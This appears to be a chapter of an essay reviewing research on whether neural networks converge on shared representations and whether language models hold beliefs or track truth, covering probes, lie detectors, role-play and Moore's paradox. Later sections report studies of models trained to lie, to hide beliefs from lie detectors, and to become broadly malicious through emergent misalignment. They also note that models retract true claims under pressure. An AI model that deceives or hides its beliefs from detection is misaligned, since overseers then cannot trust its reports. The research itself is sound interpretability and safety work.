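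To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the best match each time. They then counted only the part of a score above what shuffling usually produces. If the real score is 0.30 and shuffled captions rarely exceed 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.13. With this correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement.

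You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the overall measures cover all the items and depend on exact distances. They therefore tested a measure that covers all the items but ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each network, then counts how many links two networks share. This agreement also increased with ability, even after correction. The increase faded when they required the lengths of the links to match too, which suggests that the networks agree on which items to link but much less on the distances between them.

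Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how detailed the agreement is. With a thousand pictures, a vision network and a language network may both match a car with the only other car in the set. With millions, the vision network can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language network finds a caption about the same model. When the researchers increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

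*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this fall to the measure, which becomes a harder test in larger collections because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand. But two language networks, or two vision networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest hundredth of all items as neighbours, agreement between vision and language held steady. So vision and language networks form the same broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but arrange the members of each category differently.

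Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer agree more with vision networks as they improve on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace this partly to poor captions. With careful human-written captions, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision network was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematical problems had no significant correlation with agreement. This doesn't count against Minsky, because the test compares photographs with descriptions and hardly involves numbers. Even with the better captions, agreement between vision and language networks was only a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two networks of the same kind.

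### Translation without a dictionary

The most striking evidence for convergence comes from networks that all process text. If you had two maps of the same country without any names, one of them upside down, you could match the towns on one to the towns on the other, provided they formed an irregular enough pattern. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something similar with text embeddings.

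A program was trained on a million embeddings from each of two networks, with no text appearing in both sets. It learned to convert each kind of embedding into a common form and back. During training, it had to produce embeddings that another program couldn't tell from real ones, recover the original embedding after a round trip, and preserve the similarities between texts.

To test the result, the researchers translated an embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates came from the same text. Between networks with different basic designs, the match was correct 82 to 100 percent of the time on texts like those used in training. On medical records, it was correct 60 percent of the time for one pair of networks and 1 percent for another. Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective, so it is narrower than the original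 hypothesis. But it is stronger within that range, because they claim that a program can learn to translate between the networks without matched examples.

Some of the similarity they found may also come from shared origins rather than independent development. Three of the networks were built on an earlier one called BERT, and for these the researchers could leave the embeddings unchanged and still find the right text almost every time. That would be an extraordinary coincidence if the networks had developed separately. They probably inherited their arrangement of texts from BERT, as primates may have inherited their ways of reasoning from a common ancestor.

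### Are the networks independent?

Networks with no common ancestor still learn from data made by the same people. Koepke and colleagues think agreement on broad categories is to be expected because the networks' internet data overlap. Vision networks learn from photographs people chose to take, and language networks learn from text people chose to write, often about the same things. Huh and colleagues note that researchers also tend to build systems that resemble human minds and run well on the available hardware.

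Their own example of colour shows how hard it is to remove the human contribution. Language models arrange colour words roughly as people perceive colours, and a simple analysis of which colours occur together in photographs gives a similar arrangement. But the texts come from people with human eyes, and cameras record red, green and blue because those suit human eyes. An animal with different colour receptors might arrange colours differently, and neither the texts nor the photographs would show this.

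Overlapping data can also spread mistakes. If thousands of websites repeat the same false story, networks trained on them may represent it the same way. Agreement would be better evidence that a representation fits the world if it appeared between a network trained on human data and, say, a robot that had learned only from its own sensors. Huh and colleagues note that robotics doesn't yet have a standard way to represent the world, so nobody can make this comparison on the same scale.

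I think the evidence supports only the claim that systems learning from human records for many purposes come to group things in similar ways. This fits the argument that agents with many tasks have to make many of the same distinctions, but it is only weak evidence about minds that learned from other sources.

### From shared groupings to a concept of truth

Similar groupings don't establish that two networks have the same concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis lacks an account of what fixes a representation's content. Suppose a network enters a particular state when it receives a picture of a horse, and sometimes when it receives one of a cow at dusk. The state may represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or represent "horse or cow at dusk" and always be right. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Another network whose states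 occur on the same occasions would get a perfect similarity score on either reading. The score is therefore evidence about what the networks' states track, but it can't show that either network has states that can be false.

The experiments give even less reason to think that the networks share a concept of truth. They compare how networks represent dogs, cars and scenes, not how they represent mistakes. A photograph can show an empty lawn but can't express the claim that no dog is on it, and Koepke and colleagues list negation among the things that text can express and images can't. Every picture in the collection could have the same neighbours in a vision network as in a language network even if only the language network could represent a caption as false.

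## True and false in language models

Language models, unlike vision networks, produce sentences that call claims true or false. Researchers can also record and alter everything that happens inside a language model, which they cannot do with a chimpanzee.

Language models are a difficult test case because of how they are trained. A training program shows the model the start of a passage, and the model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of one. The program then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. The passages come from encyclopaedias, but also from novels, propaganda and posts by people who are honestly mistaken. To predict the next line of a flat-earther's post, a model has to predict a falsehood. Developers then train most models further to give answers that people rate highly, and people don't always give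 true answers the best ratings.

### Prediction and belief

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. After "New Orleans is in", it assigns "Louisiana" a high probability because people tend to write that word next. Someone who believes that New Orleans is in Louisiana can drive there and find out if she is wrong. Shanahan thinks we ordinarily use the word "belief" for agents with this kind of contact with the world.

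Shanahan's claim that language models don't literally have beliefs is partly about how to use words. In *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”* (2024), he explains that when a model and a person say the same thing, it may be appropriate to say that the person believes it but not that the model does. He places the bare model at the bottom of a hierarchy of systems. Talk of belief needs fewer caveats for systems higher up, such as those that use tools or control robots.

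Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the argument from prediction fails to distinguish what a system was trained to do from how it does it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more offspring, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped those ancestors reproduce. Similarly, a model that has to predict thousands of texts about Louisiana may do best by storing where New Orleans is. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

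This answers the argument from training, but not the point about contact with the world. A bare model that puts New Orleans in the wrong state has no way to check. Many current systems can search the web or run a program and read the result, so they get some of the feedback Shanahan had in mind and rank higher in his hierarchy. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the related worry that a system whose only inputs are strings of text couldn't understand prompts about the outside world. The partial agreement between language and vision networks counts somewhat against this worry.

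### Reading truth from the inside

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. They feed the model many statements that they know to be true or false. For each one, they record the list of numbers, h, that some layer of the network computes at the end of the statement, where information from all the earlier words is available. The probe never sees the statement itself. A common kind gives it the score

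> 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. If this also works on new statements, the model's activity differs along the direction w depending on whether a statement is true.

Even a perfect probe would show only that something in the model correlates with truth. A doctor can estimate someone's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. Researchers would need further experiments to show that a model uses the difference between true and false. And a model could use that difference without grasping that its own claims may be wrong.

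In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", covering six subjects. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model, and then added statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the percentage of statements that probes on one late layer classified correctly.

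| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original statements | 82 | 77 |
| Negated statements, with no negated set in training | 37 | 46 |
| Negated statements, after training on another negated set | 57 | 63 |

Guessing would get about 50 percent right. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18 percent of the negated facts right, so these probes responded to the word a little, but not as a truth detector should. They had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in simple statements, such as whether the words often appear together.

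In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a different method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which the scores of a claim and its negation add up to 1. But many properties other than truth meet this condition. For example, most people in Western countries believe either the claim or its negation for most claims in such tests, so the method could find a direction that tracks what they believe instead of what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes didn't generalise well either.

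Later probes did better. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions that separated true from false statements on several subjects, though negated statements about cities seemed to need a different direction. Ordinary probes also place every statement on a scale from false to true, even when the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises the assumptions behind earlier probes and proposes one with more than two categories.

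### How a truth signal can arise

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that separating true from false helps a system predict text because false statements tend to occur together. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the earth is flat.

They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have. About 2 percent of the events were labelled certain not to have happened, and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because such labels usually record how a text presents an event. A strike would get the same label if the article accurately reported that it didn't take place.

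Their main evidence comes from small networks trained on invented sequences. Each sequence contains two subjects, and each subject is followed by an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading can predict the second attribute better. If there are very many possible attributes, its average gain is

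> −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is a full bit when half the sequences are correct, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. Even at 99 percent, the networks learned to distinguish true sequences from false ones. They memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 rounds of training, and a signal separating the two kinds of sequence appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

In the simplest version, the signal arises as follows:

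1. The network retrieves the attribute it has stored for the first subject and combines it with the one it has just read, with the opposite sign.
2. If the two match, they largely cancel out. If they don't, large numbers remain.
3. The next step rescales all the numbers to a standard overall size. After a match, this magnifies what is left, including the stored answer for the second subject.
4. The network then predicts that answer confidently. After a mismatch it spreads its probabilities more widely.

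When every sequence was correct, the networks that could learn all their settings never developed the signal, although a simpler version with some settings fixed did. This makes sense, because telling truths from falsehoods doesn't help a system predict sequences that are all true.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model, Llama 3 8B, by putting true or false sentences before a sentence about what language someone speaks. The model gave the correct language about four and a half times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity for false statements from its average for true ones, and added a multiple of the difference to its activity while it was running. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. The model therefore uses the signal, or something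 that changes along with it.

However, the signal may mainly reflect how reliable the source of the text is. The model compares a claim with what it has stored, which is whatever its training texts stated most often. If the two conflict, the model predicts more mistakes from the same writer. In the invented sequences, "true" means "frequent", and a network trained on texts that mostly repeated the same mistake would presumably treat the mistake as true.

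### Four standards for belief

Finding a signal in a language model doesn't show that the signal is a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for counting a state as a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about most claims that the model should be right about, since otherwise it couldn't help explain the model's success. Probes on recent models do well on this criterion. In Llama 3 8B, for example, a simple classifier separated true from false statements with over 95 percent accuracy. But the tests can include only settled claims, and the true ones among these are also widely accepted, so a high score doesn't establish whether the model tracks truth or wide acceptance.

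*Coherence* requires the states for related claims to fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and a probe that works on two claims should also work when "and" joins them. The early probes did badly on this requirement. The problem could lie in the probes rather than the models, since another method might have found a more coherent state in the same network.

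*Uniformity* requires a model to track truth with the same kind of state for every subject, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this standard for practical reasons. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could identify them in a new case. Recent results are discouraging. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had instructions or motives to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. He also trained 13 models to hide beliefs that they revealed in their written reasoning. Every detector that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models. A detector that read the written reasoning still had an accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used such reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. He concludes that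 current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as an agent relies on a belief. For example, a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain should recommend something else if researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. The experiment on Llama 3 8B is evidence of this kind, but it changed only how the model completed simple factual sentences. Practical advice depends on many claims at once, so it is harder to predict how changing one belief should affect the advice.

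Models therefore meet the standards of accuracy and use reasonably well for simple facts, while the evidence for coherence and uniformity is mixed.

### One degree of belief behind many answers

Researchers can also test a model's coherence without examining its internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number, interpreted as a credence, can predict what a model will do. They tested nine models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result.

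For each case, the researchers asked 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely the event was and 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a model might have to choose a = 1

- if the event is at least 20 percent likely,
- given that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or
- as a bet that wins four points if the event occurs and loses one point if it doesn't.

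An agent that maximises expected value chooses a = 1 in all three at a credence of 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. Smolin and Wilder inferred a credence z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others, assuming that a higher z always makes a = 1 more likely:

> log( P(a = 1) / P(a = 0) ) = α + β log( z / (1 − z) ), with β > 0.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often required a higher credence when the decision was described as a bet. This effect was largely absent from the strongest models. Asking a strong model for a probability also gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

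This is good evidence of coherence, but it has the same limits as Savage's theorem. Real models can't be lookup tables, since the cases are new to them, so all 16 answers probably depend on some shared state. But a model that was confidently wrong about every patient could still get a perfect score.

The results also leave it unclear whose beliefs these are. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Two copies of a model with the same weights and the same medical records may therefore hold different beliefs about a patient.

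### Playing Darwin

A model can also play a character who holds false beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model's truth signal follows the character. Their 15 characters were either historical figures, such as Darwin, or types of people from past periods. For each, they wrote 120 false claims that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

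They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B depended on how they had trained it:

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
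| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14 percent | 35 percent |
| To adopt the character's voice and worldview more deeply | 0.12 | 62 percent | 70 percent |
| On harmful advice, with no character | 0.28 | 56 percent | 82 percent |

The last row concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious in general. The rise of 0.28 in that row is for different claims, which deny historical atrocities or praise those who committed them, so it isn't strictly comparable with the figures in the other rows.

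After the lightest training, the model played its characters fluently but usually gave up their false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. When a claim was both true and acceptable to the character, the model defended it 65 percent of the time. This is roughly how an actor behaves, and it suggests that what a model asserts can differ from a more stable state that guides its other answers. The deeper training seems to have changed that state too. It also raised the rate at which the model denied modern truths by 37.5 percentage points.

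The probe results are less secure than the behaviour. After the lightest training, the characters' false beliefs had an average score of 0.43, so they must already have scored about 0.38 beforehand, far above other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues grant that their probes may partly track how plausible a claim is. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. A probe that recognised only the conspiracy theorist's style could separate his answers from ordinary ones but couldn't tell which of his answers were true. Still, in the experiment on Darwin and the others, a higher probe score for a claim made the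 model more likely to defend it, so the scores weren't measuring style alone.

### What models make of assertion and error

It sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although both halves may be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained that anyone who asserts something implies that she believes it. Someone who sees the absurdity seems to understand how assertion, belief and fact are connected.

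In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with 200 sentences of this kind, spoken by an imaginary person called Robin. Eleven models were from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models judged Moore's sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. Their answers also depended on what Robin was doing. When she read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added a comment of her own, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by 53 percentage points among models that reasoned before answering, while acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by 6 points.

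The models were less consistent when the researchers asked about Robin's state of mind. Suppose engineers have shown Robin that a glass walkway is safe, but she can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models answered that she wouldn't say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is", and would instead say that it isn't safe. When asked separately who might say that sentence, many of the same models picked someone in exactly her position. Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than by thinking about speakers. A philosophy student might also mention Moore, but she would probably notice that her two answers conflict.

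In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues reported a more basic confusion in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact*. When a user said he believed something false and asked whether he believed it, models often corrected the mistake instead of confirming that he believed it. They did better with the false beliefs of third parties. Saying that someone believes a falsehood requires separating the belief from the facts, so this failure bears directly on the appearance–reality distinction. The failure may come from training that rewards models for correcting users. Zheng and colleagues tested newer models, but they used a different test, so their results don't settle whether newer models still make this mistake.

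Both studies are about other people's beliefs. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, have some evidence on how models judge their own claims. They trained models to lie and then asked them to classify their own statements as truthful or not. The average score was 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 when a model with extra training in honesty did the classifying.

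To recognise a lie, though, a model only has to detect that a statement conflicts with what it has stored. The model that retracted Darwin's view of the aether, which the researchers had inserted into its response, also only had to detect such a conflict. Neither task requires the model to consider, as the lost scout did, that its own view could be wrong.

Language models write "I was wrong" when users point out errors, but their training texts contain many such apologies, and models also retract true claims under pressure. Researchers have also decoded measures of uncertainty from models' internal activity. A model that used such a measure to decide which answers to check would resemble the rhesus monkeys that declined memory tests. Like the monkeys, it might be responding to the measure without any thought about being wrong.
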